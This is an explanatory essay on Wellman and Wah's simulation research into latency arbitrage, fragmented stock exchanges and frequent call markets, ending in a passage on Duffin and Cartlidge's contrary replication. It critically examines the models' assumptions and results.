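# Michael Wellman on latency arbitrage, high-frequency trading and frequent call markets

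## Why exchanges reward speed, and the remedy Wellman proposed in 2009

Michael Wellman is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who designs electronic markets. Since July 2009 he has argued that stock exchanges should match buyers with sellers at short fixed intervals, about once a second, instead of continuously. He and Elaine Wah, then his doctoral student, built simulated markets to measure how very fast traders affect everyone's gains from trade. They studied latency, the time a trader needs to receive, process and act on new information, and high-frequency trading, automated trading that profits from having lower latency than others.

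### How a continuous exchange matches orders

A limit order is an order to buy at no more, or sell at no less, than a stated price. The exchange keeps unfilled limit orders in an order book. The highest buy price in the book is the BID, the lowest sell price is the ASK, and the gap between them is the spread. Suppose the BID is 104 and the ASK is 110. A new buy order at 112 trades immediately at 110, because the order already in the book sets the price. A new buy order at 106 has no matching seller, so it joins the book and becomes the new BID.

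Virtually every stock market uses a continuous double auction, in which a trade happens the moment a matching order is present, so whoever arrives first gets it. Suppose good news lifts the value of a share to 120 while somebody's sell order still stands at 110. The first trader to reach the exchange gains 10, and the runner-up gains nothing. "Winning a race by one microsecond is as good as winning by a minute," Wellman said in a University of Michigan press release, *High-frequency trading tactic lowers investor profits* (2013). The slow seller has suffered adverse selection, which means that a standing order tends to fill just when new information has made its price a bad one.

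### Many exchanges and one late quote

Speed is profitable even on a single exchange, and the United States has more than 40 venues for trading stocks, according to a count cited by Wah and Wellman (2016) in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*. Each venue keeps its own order book, so the best price for a share can differ from one venue to the next.

In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, tried to link the trading venues through a set of rules called Regulation NMS. Its core, Rule 611, requires venues to have procedures against "trade-throughs", meaning trades at a worse price than another venue is displaying. The SEC now wants to repeal that rule, for reasons given in its *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). The rule was still in force in October 2026, when an investor newsletter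 article, Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026), reported that an SEC official expected it to end in early 2027.

Exchanges send their best buy and sell prices to a central processor, which combines them into a public quote, the National Best Bid and Offer (NBBO), so that orders can be routed to the best price. Collecting and publishing the prices takes on the order of milliseconds, so the public quote is wrong for that long after a price changes.

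Wah and Wellman give an example of how a fast trader can use those milliseconds for latency arbitrage. The public quote shows a best buy price of 104 and a best sell price of 110. An investor sends an order to sell at 105 to exchange 1. Nobody is bidding 105, so the order waits there. The true best sell price is now 105, but the public quote still shows 110. A second investor, whose orders go to exchange 2 by default, now wants to buy at up to 109. The public quote shows no seller at 109 or less, so this order waits on exchange 2. A trader who takes data directly from both exchanges sees the two orders, buys at 105 on exchange 1, sells at 109 on exchange 2, and keeps 4 without risk. With an up-to-date quote, the second investor's order would have gone to exchange 1 and filled at 105, so in this example the arbitrageur's entire profit comes from the buyer.

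The arbitrageur has in effect computed the next NBBO before the official processor could publish it. Wah and Wellman call this private forecast NBBO\*. It is profitable only until a faster trader computes an NBBO\*\*, which anticipates NBBO\*, and takes the profit first. Each firm therefore has reason to pay for further small gains in speed, including space for its computers inside the exchange's data centre. Spread Networks laid a fibre-optic cable for such traders, but a microwave link made it obsolete less than two years after it was completed. The consultancy Tabb Group estimated that the industry spent about $1.5 billion on reducing latency in 2013.

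Speeding up the official processor would shrink the window but not close it, since computing and sending a quote always takes some time. Fast traders can also outrun other traders' orders. *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, a set of slides (Wellman, 2016), gives the example of a New York trader who splits a large order among several exchanges. The first piece reaches an exchange in Weehawken, just through the Lincoln Tunnel. Fast traders who see it there try to beat the remaining pieces to the exchanges in Mahwah and Carteret, on a scale of about 200 microseconds.

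### Matching once a second

Wellman published his remedy on 30 July 2009 in a blog post titled "Countering High-Frequency Trading". As his 2016 slides summarise the argument, the arms race is an artefact of running the market in continuous time, where even the smallest difference in speed matters. An exchange can remove the artefact by trading periodically, say every second, and hiding the orders that arrive in between. Economists call such an exchange a frequent call market or a frequent batch auction. Wellman wrote about the idea again in June 2013 in "Trading Faster Than the Speed of Reality", an article for the news site TechCrunch. He and his colleagues later cited the article for the point that periodic matching brings the pace of trading closer to the pace at which economic information arrives.

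Others in the debate also liked the idea of a call market but disagreed about who should be responsible for it. An addendum to the Messy Matters blog post *High-Frequency Trading and the Robot-Led Holocaust* backed Wellman's one-second proposal, arguing that people design financial markets deliberately and may as well design efficient ones. Giberson's *We Can "Cure" High Frequency Trading* also suggested a call market, though he saw little value in running it more often than every five or ten minutes. But he doubted that fast trading was a matter for public policy. If the arms race was wasting exchange members' money, he argued, the exchanges had a motive to fix it themselves.

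A call market collects orders during the clearing interval, the time between two matchings, and then processes them together. Duffin and Cartlidge (2019), in *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets*, work through one clearing with six buy and six sell orders. The exchange pairs the highest buy order with the lowest sell order, then the next highest with the next lowest, and stops when the buyer's price falls below the seller's.

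| Buy order | Sell order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | 77 | Trade at 104 |
| 130 | 88 | Trade at 104 |
| 112 | 96 | Trade at 104 |
| 108 | 115 | No trade |
| 100 | 130 | No trade |
| 90 | 135 | No trade |

All three trades take place at one price, 104, midway between the lowest successful buy order (112) and the highest successful sell order (96). The other six orders carry over to the next interval, and the exchange publishes the best of them as its new quote of BID 108, ASK 115.

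Waiting can increase the gains from trade even when there are no fast traders. If each limit price is the trader's true valuation of the share, the three successful buyers value their shares at 375 in all and the three sellers at 261, so the total gain from trade, or surplus, is 114. Now suppose the same orders reach a continuous exchange in an unlucky sequence. The seller at 77 trades with the buyer at 108, the seller at 115 with the buyer at 133, the seller at 88 with the buyer at 130, and the seller at 96 with the buyer at 112. There are now four trades instead of three, but the surplus drops to 107 because the extra trade has in effect moved a share from somebody who values it at 115 to somebody who values it at 108.

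Under the midpoint rule, the buyer who offered 108 would also like to trade at 104 but cannot. Wah and Wellman describe a clearing price at which supply equals demand, which in this example lies between 108 and 112. The same three pairs trade under either rule and the surplus is the same, but the split between buyers and sellers changes, which affects how much speed is worth.

In the earlier example, a sell order stands at 110 for a share that news has just made worth 120. If the order came in during the current interval, nobody else can see it, so no fast trader can target it. An order left over from the previous clearing is less hidden, because the exchange may have published it as the ASK. But fast traders who want the share can't get it merely by arriving first, so they have to outbid each other. If several bid 119, then 119 is a single price that equates supply and demand, and at that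 price the slow seller receives most of the value of the news. (Midpoint pricing would give 114.50 and leave a fast trader with a good deal more.) The exchange also gives no priority to orders that arrive early in the interval, so arriving a microsecond before a rival in the same interval gives a trader no advantage.

### The letter of December 2013

The fullest statement of the design is a letter of 11 December 2013 to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, which had asked for comments on automated trading (Wah, Barr and colleagues, 2013). Wellman and Wah wrote it with the finance professor Uday Rajan and the law professor Michael Barr, a former Treasury official and a key architect of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law. They endorsed frequent call markets over the other curbs on fast trading that the regulator was considering, which they thought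 left the inefficiency of continuous matching in place. They cited their own simulations, in which clearing the market once a second raised total surplus. They gave one second as an example and expected a range of intervals to work, long enough to deter races and short enough to keep prices timely.

Some supporters of call markets wanted the exchange to clear at random moments, so that nobody could time an order for the last instant. Wah and colleagues rejected the idea. Suppose a fast trader is one millisecond ahead of everyone else and the market clears every second. With a fixed schedule, the lead matters only if news breaks in the last millisecond before a clearing, a chance of about one in a thousand. With random clearing, the lead matters only if the clearing falls within a millisecond after the news, and the chance is again about one in a thousand. Random timing therefore spreads the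 reward for speed over the whole interval without changing its expected size. This calculation assumes that news arrives independently of the clearing schedule, so an announcement scheduled for the same instant as a clearing would be an exception. If a regulator insisted on random times, the letter recommended cryptographic methods to guarantee that the times were random and that nobody knew them in advance.

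Without time priority, an exchange needs another way to choose among orders at the same price when it cannot fill them all. One proposal before the regulator, time-weighted pro rata allocation, would give every tied order a share and older orders a larger one. The letter supported some form of pro rata sharing for a call market, but described the time weighting as largely redundant once periodic clearing had removed the race to be first. It suggested finer price steps to make ties rarer if they remained a worry.

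They were firmer about secrecy. An exchange that sold some customers an early look at the sealed orders would restore the advantage the design removes, so they asked regulators in the letter to hold exchanges accountable for keeping orders secret and to bar preferential access by anyone. They also asked regulators to confirm that sealed orders would not break disclosure rules, and that brokers required to seek the best execution could send orders to a market that clears periodically.

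The letter cited insufficient information about costs and benefits to recommend firmly that regulators mandate call markets, or even encourage them. It added that there was no apparent economic reason why the two kinds of market could not run side by side. The university's press release six months earlier was less cautious, stating that the researchers recommended regulatory changes to move to a call market.

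### Objections to the design

Wah, Hurd and Wellman (2015), in *Strategic Market Choice*, gathered the objections that critics had raised by then and attributed most of them to "misconceptions or unfounded speculation". One critic, Featherstone, had warned that traders would snipe, holding back their orders to act on news just before the clearing. The paper gives the same answer as the letter, that the window for sniping is a tiny part of the interval and a sniper faces a hidden book and competing bids. This is a good argument, but the paper does not test it. As the paper acknowledges, its model rules out sniping by assumption, because the simulated traders cannot choose when within the interval to submit an order.

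Ross, another critic, expected traders to race to place the first order in each batch. They would have reason to do so only if the call market rewarded early orders, which it doesn't need to do. Traders compete on price instead, and ties should be uncommon anyway because no trader knows the clearing price in advance.

Other sceptics held that if several call markets traded the same share, regulators would have to make them all clear at the same instant. Wah, Hurd and Wellman called this unnecessary, again because hidden orders already reduce what a fast trader can gain. This reply seems less complete than the other two. If one market clears half a second before another, nearly everyone with a computer has time to use the first market's price in the second, but if the gap is two milliseconds, only the fastest traders do. They know the first market's price even when the second market's orders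 are hidden. Competition among them would push the second market's price towards the new value, so they would gain less from their speed than on a continuous exchange, but they would still gain something.

Many exchanges already open and close the trading day with such an auction. Wah, Hurd and Wellman attributed the absence of frequent call markets partly to inertia, since an electronic exchange has to add a delay on purpose, and that looks like a step backwards to investors used to immediate trades. They accepted that advocates like themselves had to show that anyone would choose to trade in such a market.

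## The two-market model of 2013

To support the claims about surplus in their December 2013 letter, Wah and colleagues attached a paper that Wah and Wellman had presented at a conference in Philadelphia that June. The two wanted to know whether a latency arbitrageur merely takes money from other traders or also shrinks the total gains from trade. Real trading records could not settle this, because academics could rarely get millisecond-level order data, and even complete records would cover only the market rules that exchanges had actually used. Wah and Wellman therefore built a simulation in which they could run the same orders through several sets of rules.

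### The investors

The model has one stock, traded on two continuous exchanges. Ordinary investors, called background traders, arrive at random, on average one every 13 or 14 milliseconds. Each has a home exchange, places one limit order for one share, and never revises it.

An investor's valuation begins with a "fundamental" value that is common to everyone and moves with the news at each time step:

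rₜ = max{0, κr̄ + (1 − κ)rₜ₋₁ + uₜ}

The fundamental value has a long-run average r̄ of 100,000. With κ at 0.05, it moves 5% of the way back to that average at each step, and then a random shock uₜ is added. An investor's valuation is the fundamental value at the time of arrival plus a random personal deviation, which represents things like a need for cash or a holding in a related share. The valuation stays fixed from then on.

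A coin toss decides whether the investor buys or sells. The investor then picks a price by the "zero-intelligence" rule, which economists often use as a minimal model of trading. A buyer with valuation v bids a random price between v − R and v, and a seller asks a random price between v and v + R. Wah and Wellman set R at 2,000, so investors demand an average profit of 1,000, or about 1% of the share's average value. Investors ignore past trades and current quotes when they choose a price. The quotes affect only which exchange receives the order.

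### Routing and the arbitrageur

The public quote, or NBBO, is delayed by δ, so a change in an exchange's best price at time t reaches the NBBO at t + δ. A buy order at price p goes to the investor's home exchange unless the NBBO shows an immediate trade at a better price on the other exchange. This means that the ASK in the NBBO is at most p and lower than the ASK on the home exchange. The rule for sell orders is the mirror image.

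The arbitrageur sees both order books without delay. Call the higher of the two BIDs BID\* and the lower of the two ASKs ASK\*. The arbitrageur trades whenever

BID\* > (1 + α) × ASK\*

where α is 0.001, so the gap must exceed a tenth of a percent. It then sends a buy order to the exchange with the cheap seller and a sell order to the exchange with the generous buyer, both priced at the midpoint. The orders already in the books set the prices, so the arbitrageur pays ASK\* and receives BID\*. To make it infinitely fast, the researchers had it act at the end of every event that could change a price, before anyone else could move.

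These rules produce the example in the previous section. The sell order at 105 is above the public BID of 104, so it stays on exchange 1. The buy order at 109 is below the outdated public ASK of 110, so it stays on exchange 2. The arbitrageur sends a buy order and a sell order at 107, for a profit of 4.

The arbitrageur does not reduce total surplus in this example, because the share still passes from the same seller to the same buyer and the 4 is a transfer. The arbitrageur would reduce total surplus only by causing trades between the wrong buyers and sellers.

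### The experiment

Wah and Wellman compared four markets: the two exchanges with the arbitrageur, the two exchanges without it, a single continuous exchange, and a single call market. Each simulation had 250 investors and lasted 15,000 steps of one millisecond. They ran 200 simulations for each delay in the public quote, from zero to 1,000 milliseconds, and set the call market's clearing interval equal to that delay. They fed identical orders to all four markets, so a difference in results could come only from the market rules.

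A buyer's surplus is the valuation minus the price, and a seller's is the price minus the valuation. The researchers multiplied each by e^(−ρT), where T is the number of milliseconds the order waited before it traded. With ρ at 0.0006, each additional second of waiting removes about 45% of the remaining surplus. They meant the discount to represent a general preference for trading sooner, since interest over a few seconds is negligible. They chose a steep rate to tilt the test against their own proposal, because a call market makes people wait. An infinitely fast arbitrageur doesn't wait, so the discount doesn't reduce its gains.

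### What the arbitrageur did to surplus

At every delay above zero, investors lost more than the arbitrageur gained, so total surplus, including the arbitrageur's profit, was lower than it was without the arbitrageur. With no delay, the NBBO was always right, no arbitrage opportunities arose, and all the continuous markets produced the same trades.

Wah and Wellman published the surplus totals only as graphs. Duffin and Cartlidge, who later rebuilt the model, put total surplus at long delays at roughly 3.0 million without the arbitrageur and 2.8 million with it, a loss of about 7%. With a single continuous exchange, it was about 2.95 million. The 7% figure should not be applied to a real stock market. Wah and Wellman said the model showed the direction of the effect but could not support a dollar figure, according to the university's press release, *High-frequency trading tactic lowers investor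 profits*.

The middle figure is odd because splitting a market in two makes it harder for buyers and sellers to find each other, yet without an arbitrageur the split market did better than the single one. The reason is that, as described earlier, an unlucky sequence of orders can lower the surplus in continuous trading. *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, the 2016 version of the study, illustrates this with four orders. Two sellers are waiting, and two buyers arrive, willing to pay 9 and 15. The totals in the example imply that the sellers want 8 and 11. Everyone's limit price is assumed to be their valuation.

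If the buyer at 15 arrives first, that buyer trades with the seller at 8, for a surplus of 7. The buyer at 9 can't afford the remaining seller's price of 11, so trading stops. If the buyer at 9 arrives first, that buyer trades with the seller at 8, for a surplus of 1, and the buyer at 15 has to trade with the seller at 11, for a surplus of 4. The trade between the buyer at 9 and the seller at 8 reduces total surplus from 7 to 5.

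The sellers could instead be on different exchanges, with the seller at 8 newly arrived on exchange 1 and the seller at 11 on exchange 2. The buyer at 9 arrives on exchange 2 before the public quote shows the offer at 8, so this order waits. The late quote has accidentally prevented the bad trade between the buyer at 9 and the seller at 8. By the time the buyer at 15 arrives, the quote shows that offer. This buyer trades with the seller at 8, and total surplus is 7.

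An arbitrageur would have bought at 8 and sold at 9 as soon as the buyer at 9 arrived, making a profit of 1. The buyer at 15 would then have had to trade with the seller at 11. Total surplus would have been 5, with 1 going to the arbitrageur and 4 to everyone else. Without the arbitrageur, everyone else would have had 7, so the arbitrageur's profit of 1 would have cost them 3.

The trade counts fit this account. The split market without arbitrage had slightly fewer trades than the single continuous exchange but more surplus, so its average trade produced more surplus. Wah and Wellman also point out that the market with the arbitrageur had the most transactions and much less surplus per transaction. This is weaker evidence, because an arbitrageur always needs two transactions to connect one buyer with one seller.

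This explains only part of the fall in surplus, though. Undoing the accidental benefit of a split market would only bring surplus back down to the level of a single exchange, and it fell further. Stale quotes are a likely reason. If the buyer at 15 had arrived on exchange 2 before the offer at 8 became public, this buyer would have traded immediately with the seller at 11, even though a better partner was available on exchange 1. An arbitrageur can't prevent such a trade, however fast it is, because it acts only after the trade has happened.

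### What the call market did

A call market would collect all four orders, match the buyer at 15 with the seller at 8, and leave the other two unmatched. The late quote led to the same result by accident. Whether the call market is worth the wait depends on the clearing interval. The table compares total surplus in the call market and on the two continuous exchanges, using the significance tests that Wah and Wellman report.

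| Clearing interval and quote delay | Call market compared with two exchanges and an arbitrageur | Call market compared with two exchanges and no arbitrageur |
|---|---|---|
| 100–600 ms | Higher | Higher |
| 700 ms | Higher | No significant difference |
| 800–900 ms | Higher | Lower |
| 1,000 ms | No significant difference | Lower |

The last row does not fit the letter's claim about clearing once a second, which Wah and colleagues said held even with steep discounting. The attached paper supports that claim at intervals from 100 to 900 milliseconds, but not at one second. This was partly by design, because Wah and Wellman had looked for the smallest discount rate that would make the call market lose its lead somewhere in the range they tested. With more patient investors, the call market would probably have stayed ahead at one second too, but then the claim should have been limited to patient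 investors.

A second in the model differs greatly from a second on a real exchange. About 75 orders arrive in a simulated second, and all 250 investors have usually arrived within three or four seconds, so a market that clears once a second has only three or four chances to match them as they arrive. A heavily traded share can attract far more than 75 orders a second. The number of orders in each batch probably matters more than the number of milliseconds between clears. If so, the best interval would differ from share to share. The number of orders probably matters more for the quote delay too. The shortest delay tested, 100 milliseconds, is far longer than the real one, but only seven or eight orders arrive during it.

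### Consolidation or batching?

A single call market that replaces two continuous exchanges brings all the orders into one place and matches them in batches. Either change could raise surplus.

The single continuous exchange helps to separate the effects of consolidation and batching, because it brings the orders together without batching them. At every delay above zero, it produced significantly more surplus than the two exchanges with an arbitrageur, so consolidation alone accounts for part of the call market's advantage. Wah and Wellman do not report a direct test of the call market against the single continuous exchange. But at intervals up to 600 milliseconds, the call market beat the two exchanges without an arbitrageur, which beat the single continuous exchange, so batching must also have contributed at those intervals.

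Batching may have added most of the gain. The researchers concluded that its benefits "appear to overshadow" those of ending latency arbitrage. If they are right, the main reason to adopt a call market is better matching, whether or not high-frequency traders are present. Someone who cared only about latency arbitrage could look for other remedies, such as a faster public quote.

The experiment did not include a fifth market, made up of two separate call markets, which is the closest to what a reform could achieve. Wah (2013), answering questions online about a video on the project, wrote that a fully centralised stock market was "most likely infeasible". She thought the existing exchanges would instead have to be synchronised to execute trades and update quotes at the same moment. That would require a way to set one price across all of them and to handle orders that matched across exchanges.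 She called the work a "preliminary exploration" of the benefits. Two years later, in the paper with Hurd, she and Wellman argued that simultaneous clearing was unnecessary. The 2013 model can't show whether it is necessary, because it has only one call market.

### Did arbitrage bring any benefits?

In Wah and Wellman's results, orders that traded did so up to about 30 milliseconds sooner with the arbitrageur present, and at prices closer to the fundamental value. These two benefits contradict their conclusion that the arbitrageur reduced efficiency with "no countervailing benefit in liquidity or any other measured market performance characteristic". The gap between BID and ASK widened, and volatility hardly changed.

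The faster trading brings little benefit. At the researchers' discount rate, trading 30 milliseconds sooner is worth less than 2% of the gain from a trade, and surplus fell even with this benefit included.

The gain in price accuracy is harder to dismiss. Without an arbitrageur, an order could sit on one exchange for some time while a matching order sat on the other, so trades tended to involve older orders whose prices reflected older news. The arbitrageur cleared these orders and made prices as accurate as on a single continuous exchange. The added accuracy could not have helped anyone in the model, because all investors know the fundamental value when they arrive and ignore market prices. Real investors, however, learn from prices, and companies use them when they raise money. The finding that arbitrage lowered surplus therefore comes from a setting where accurate prices had no use. Wah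 and Wellman acknowledged that the effect of price accuracy on efficiency needed further study.

The call market had the same weakness to a greater degree. It had the tightest spreads, and its prices were less volatile than those of the two exchanges with arbitrage. But its trades took much longer, and its prices were the least accurate. The researchers attributed the inaccuracy to stale quotes sending orders to the wrong exchange, which can't be right for a market with only one exchange. A simpler explanation is that the fundamental value changes every millisecond, while a call market sets its price from orders that may be hundreds of milliseconds old.

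### News counted as a gain from trade

The surplus figures also depend on how fast the fundamental value changes. Wah and Wellman chose their parameters "to generate sufficient arbitrage opportunities", which made the share extremely volatile. The shock in a single millisecond has a standard deviation of about 12,000, or 12% of the share's average value.

A seller might arrive when the fundamental value is 80,000, and a buyer 50 milliseconds later, when it is 120,000. Neither has any personal reason to trade. If they trade at 80,000, the surplus formula gives a total gain of 40,000, because it still uses the seller's valuation from the moment of arrival. But the share is now worth 120,000 to both of them, so the buyer gains 40,000 at the seller's expense and their combined gain is zero. The formula therefore counts the adverse selection described in the previous section as a benefit.

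The parameters imply that news accounts for about 94% of the variance in investors' valuations, and personal differences for only 6%. Most of the surplus in the 2013 results must therefore come from changes in the fundamental value between investors' arrivals.

This casts doubt on the size of the reported effects, but probably not on their direction. When Duffin and Cartlidge gave investors valuations from a fixed schedule, with no news, total surplus fell by about 30% and the ranking of the markets stayed the same. For the 2016 version, the researchers changed the formula so that both sides of a trade value the share at its final fundamental value. The common part then cancels, and only personal differences count towards total surplus.

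### One set of parameters

The experiment varied only the delay and the market rules. Ratliff-Crain (2026), in *Microstructure and Macrobehavior in the Modern U.S. Equity Market*, gives this as one reason for replicating the 2016 version instead, which covers three sets of parameters. In the letter, Wah and colleagues reported that their conclusions held in preliminary checks where investors could return and trade more than one share.

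The offset R matters most. Investors who hold out for only 1% of the share's value will accept almost any trade that isn't a loss, including many like the one between the buyer at 9 and the seller at 8. If they asked for more, fewer of these bad trades would happen on a continuous exchange, and both a split market and a call market would have less to improve. Duffin and Cartlidge later traced the surprising benefit of a split market to this one setting. Real investors would also change their prices if an arbitrageur kept taking their orders, but the simulated ones can't. Wah and Wellman called their picture of trader behaviour "exceedingly simple" and proposed studying investors who respond to the arbitrageur.

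## Traders who choose their strategies and markets, and a contrary replication, 2015–2018

In the 2016 version of the model, *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, Wah and Wellman let investors choose how far to shade their bids, meaning how far below their valuation to bid when buying or above it to ask when selling. They then compared markets in equilibrium, where no trader can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

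### Finding an equilibrium by simulation

No formula gives a trader's profit in a market this complicated, so Wah and Wellman estimated it with empirical game-theoretic analysis. They drew up a list of strategies, simulated many combinations of them, and recorded each strategy's average profit in each combination. They computed candidate equilibria from these averages and tested each candidate by letting one trader switch to each of the other strategies on the list. If a switch raised that trader's average profit, they discarded the candidate, added the better strategy and searched again.

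The list had 11 strategies. Each sets the range from which a trader draws its random offset (0 to 2,500 at the widest) and a threshold η for accepting a price already on offer. Suppose a buyer values a share at 100,000 and draws an offset of 1,000. It would normally bid 99,000. With η at 0.4, it will settle for 40% of the profit it wanted, so it buys at once if a seller is asking 99,600 or less.

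Twenty-four traders choosing among 11 strategies can produce about 131 million combinations, far too many to simulate, so Wah and Wellman approximated each market by a four-player game, which has only 1,001. In a market of 58 traders, for example, one trader picks its own strategy while the other 57 are split into three blocks of 19, with one strategy per block. The smaller game still measures what a single trader gains by switching strategies in a full-sized market. The approximation has worked well in other games but is not guaranteed to be accurate, and a strategy missing from the list could overturn any of the equilibria.

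Traders in the model now also return repeatedly, cancel their old order each time, and can hold or owe up to ten shares. News shocks are much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 2,200 per step instead of 12,000. Waiting no longer reduces surplus, which helps the call market.

### Arbitrage when investors can adapt

Wah and Wellman analysed 45 games in three environments, or sets of parameters. Environment 1 has 24 traders, who return every 20 steps on average. Environment 2 has 238 traders and environment 3 has 58, and in both they return every 200 steps. The table gives the surplus in environment 1 when the quote delay and the clearing interval are both 100 steps. Where the search found several equilibria, the table shows the one with the highest surplus for investors.

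| Market | Investors | Arbitrageur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call market | 13,471 | – | 13,471 |
| Single continuous exchange | 10,383 | – | 10,383 |
| Two exchanges, no arbitrageur | 10,373 | – | 10,373 |
| Two exchanges with arbitrageur | 5,919 | 3,487 | 9,406 |

Here the arbitrageur reduces investors' surplus by 4,454 and keeps 3,487 of that as profit, so 967 is lost, about 9% of the total surplus. The call market produces 43% more surplus than the two exchanges with arbitrage and 30% more than the single continuous exchange. As in 2013, most of its advantage does not come from stopping arbitrage.

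The call market also beat the two exchanges with arbitrage at all 13 combinations of environment and delay. Total surplus on the two exchanges was lower with the arbitrageur than without it in 12 of the 13 cases, but lower than on a single continuous exchange in only nine. In environment 1 at a delay of 600, the best equilibrium with arbitrage yielded a surplus of 11,808, compared with 11,128 on two exchanges without arbitrage and 10,383 on the single exchange. The two exchanges with arbitrage also beat the single exchange at a delay of 900 in environment 1, and at delays of 50 and 75 in environment 3.

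Comparing only the best equilibria affects the results considerably. At a delay of 100 in environment 1, the two exchanges without arbitrage have another equilibrium, worth 9,400. If traders settled there, arbitrage would cause no overall loss. At a delay of 900, the same market has three equilibria, ranging from 8,641 to 12,358, and the method cannot show which one real traders would reach.

Wah and Wellman write that the arbitrageur's profit makes up half of total surplus in environment 1, but their tables imply 33–41%. In the other two environments it is only 2–7%. They attribute the difference to investors in those two environments shading more when the arbitrageur is present, but the tables don't support this either. In the best equilibria, average shading is about 22% higher with the arbitrageur present in environment 1, but only 5% higher in environment 2 and 2% higher in environment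 3. A more likely reason is that an investor in environment 1 returns about 750 times in a run, against 50 or 25 times in the others, and each return is another chance for an order to go to the wrong exchange.

Wah and Wellman chose environments that produced plenty of arbitrage and reproduced the 2013 findings when every trader used a fixed strategy. The study therefore tests whether those findings still hold once traders adapt, and its results can't be used to estimate how common such markets are.

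### Would anyone choose a call market?

A call market is useful only if traders choose to use it. In *Computational Models of Algorithmic Trading in Financial Markets*, a summary of her doctoral work, Wah (2015) wrote that people often asked whether traders would give up immediate trades for protection from faster rivals. *Strategic Market Choice*, a 2015 paper by Wah and colleagues including Dylan Hurd, tested this with simulated traders. Each of 21 fast and 21 slow traders picks a strategy and a market, either a continuous exchange or a call market that clears every 100 steps, and stays in that market for a run of 12,000 steps.

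Fast traders in this game return only twice as often as slow ones, every 250 steps on average instead of every 500, so a slow trader's order tends to be based on older information. No trader in the game reacts within microseconds.

If everyone else is in one market, the last trader has to go there too, however bad it is. To avoid this, the researchers put fixed traders in each market, who can't move. They left these traders' gains out of the totals. There are eight fixed traders in environments I and II, 14 in III and 42 in IV, divided equally between the markets. The table shows average surplus in the equilibria where everyone chooses the same market.

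| Environment | Slow traders, call | Slow traders, continuous | All 42 traders, call | All 42 traders, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 12,567 | 12,324 | 26,993 | 26,375 |
| II | 6,353 | 5,887 | 21,050 | 21,242 |
| III | 6,367 | 5,251 | 20,217 | 19,734 |
| IV | 5,211 | No equilibrium found | 18,067 | No equilibrium found |

Slow traders do better in the call market wherever a comparison is possible, but the effect on total surplus is less clear. In environment II, the call market raises slow traders' surplus by 8% but lowers total surplus by about 1%, because fast traders lose more than slow traders gain. Wah and colleagues nevertheless describe environment II as a setting where the call market significantly improves welfare, which is true only of the slow traders.

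The researchers compare fast and slow traders to predators and prey. In environment II, a fast trader's best choice is always the market that holds all the slow traders. Slow traders are safer together, and usually join the other slow traders if those are all in one market. When the slow traders are evenly divided, a slow trader picks the call market in every case if all the fast traders are on the continuous exchange, but in only 31% of cases if they are all in the call market. In all four environments, the researchers ruled out equilibria with all the fast traders in one market and all the slow ones in the other. So the call market attracts both fast and slow traders, and makes speed less valuable.

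Environments I to III also have equilibria where everyone stays on the continuous exchange, so a new call market could fail to attract any traders. Only environment IV has no such equilibrium, and there the model assigns the call market 21 traders who can't leave. A real call market would have to attract those traders itself.

The predator-prey pattern also depends on what happens near the end of a run. Traders value a share by what they expect it to be worth at the final step, and the effect of news fades as the price returns to its average. In environments II to IV, the effect fades by 1% a step, so only 5% of a shock is left after 300 steps. News from the first 11,000 steps therefore hardly changes anyone's valuation, and the risk of holding an outdated order is concentrated in the last few hundred steps, whereas real investors face it all day. This risk is similarly concentrated in the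 2016 environments, so most of the arbitrage in them must come from personal differences and random offsets rather than from news.

The three-player approximation the researchers used for each group also caused errors. In some of the supposed equilibria, a trader in the full game would have gained by switching markets.

### How often should the market clear?

The market-choice game fixed the clearing interval at 100 steps. In the 2016 tables, the interval appears to matter, and shorter is often better. In environment 1 the call market's surplus falls from 13,471 at 100 steps to 12,613 at 900, and in environment 2 it falls from 141,816 at 50 steps to 136,961 at 100. Longer intervals leave fewer clearings in which to trade. Impatience can't explain the declines, because these figures include no penalty for waiting. But an interval can be too short, since a call market that clears at every step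 is close to a continuous exchange. In environment 3, 75 steps did better than 25, 50 or 100.

Wah and colleagues cite an estimate by Fricke and Gerig that the best clearing interval for a real share is 0.2 to 0.9 seconds, depending on factors such as its volatility and how heavily it trades. They also cite Du and Zhu's finding that fast traders prefer frequent clearing while slow traders prefer longer intervals. An exchange that sets its own interval may therefore choose the one its busiest customers want.

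Brinkman and Wellman (2017), in *Empirical Mechanism Design for Optimizing Clearing Interval in Frequent Call Markets*, set out to optimise the clearing interval. Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2021), in *Call Markets with Adaptive Clearing Intervals*, borrowed from their set of strategies and simulated markets of 40, 80 and 160 traders. At the same clearing frequency, fixed and random intervals performed about equally well. This agrees with the 2013 letter's claim that randomness brings no benefit, but it doesn't test the letter's argument about speed, because all the simulated traders are equally fast. Liu and colleagues also tried clearing the market early when buy and sell orders fell badly out of balance. With 100 times as much buying as selling, the price moved 21% under early clearing, compared with 32% at fixed intervals.

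### The contrary replication

Duffin and Cartlidge, at the University of Bristol, rebuilt the 2013 model, and their surplus figures closely matched the original graphs. They then varied R, the largest offset an investor could draw. Splitting the market raised surplus at the original setting of 2,000 but lowered it at 12,000 or more. Surplus was highest when R was a little under 30,000.

They explain the reversal by looking at who trades. At an R of 2,000, about 65% of the trades on a single exchange include somebody who would not trade at the market's proper price. When quotes arrive late, up to a fifth of orders go to the wrong exchange, which gives those orders another chance of meeting a better partner. When R is higher, there are fewer bad trades to prevent.

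They also replaced the random traders with "zero-intelligence plus" (ZIP) traders, which learn from the latest order price. A ZIP trader adjusts its profit margin a little each time, raising it when it could have got more and lowering it when it risks missing a trade. Surplus on a single exchange rose by about a quarter, and the earlier conclusions reversed. Splitting the market now lowered surplus, and longer delays lowered it further. Adding the arbitrageur brought total surplus back to slightly above the level of a single exchange, while call markets lowered surplus.

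The result on arbitrage makes sense if traders rarely make bad trades. A late quote then mostly prevents good trades, and the arbitrageur makes them possible again by connecting a buyer and a seller who couldn't see each other. The effect is small, though, since all the ZIP results for continuous markets in Duffin and Cartlidge's graph lie within about 5% of one another.

I find the result on call markets harder to interpret.

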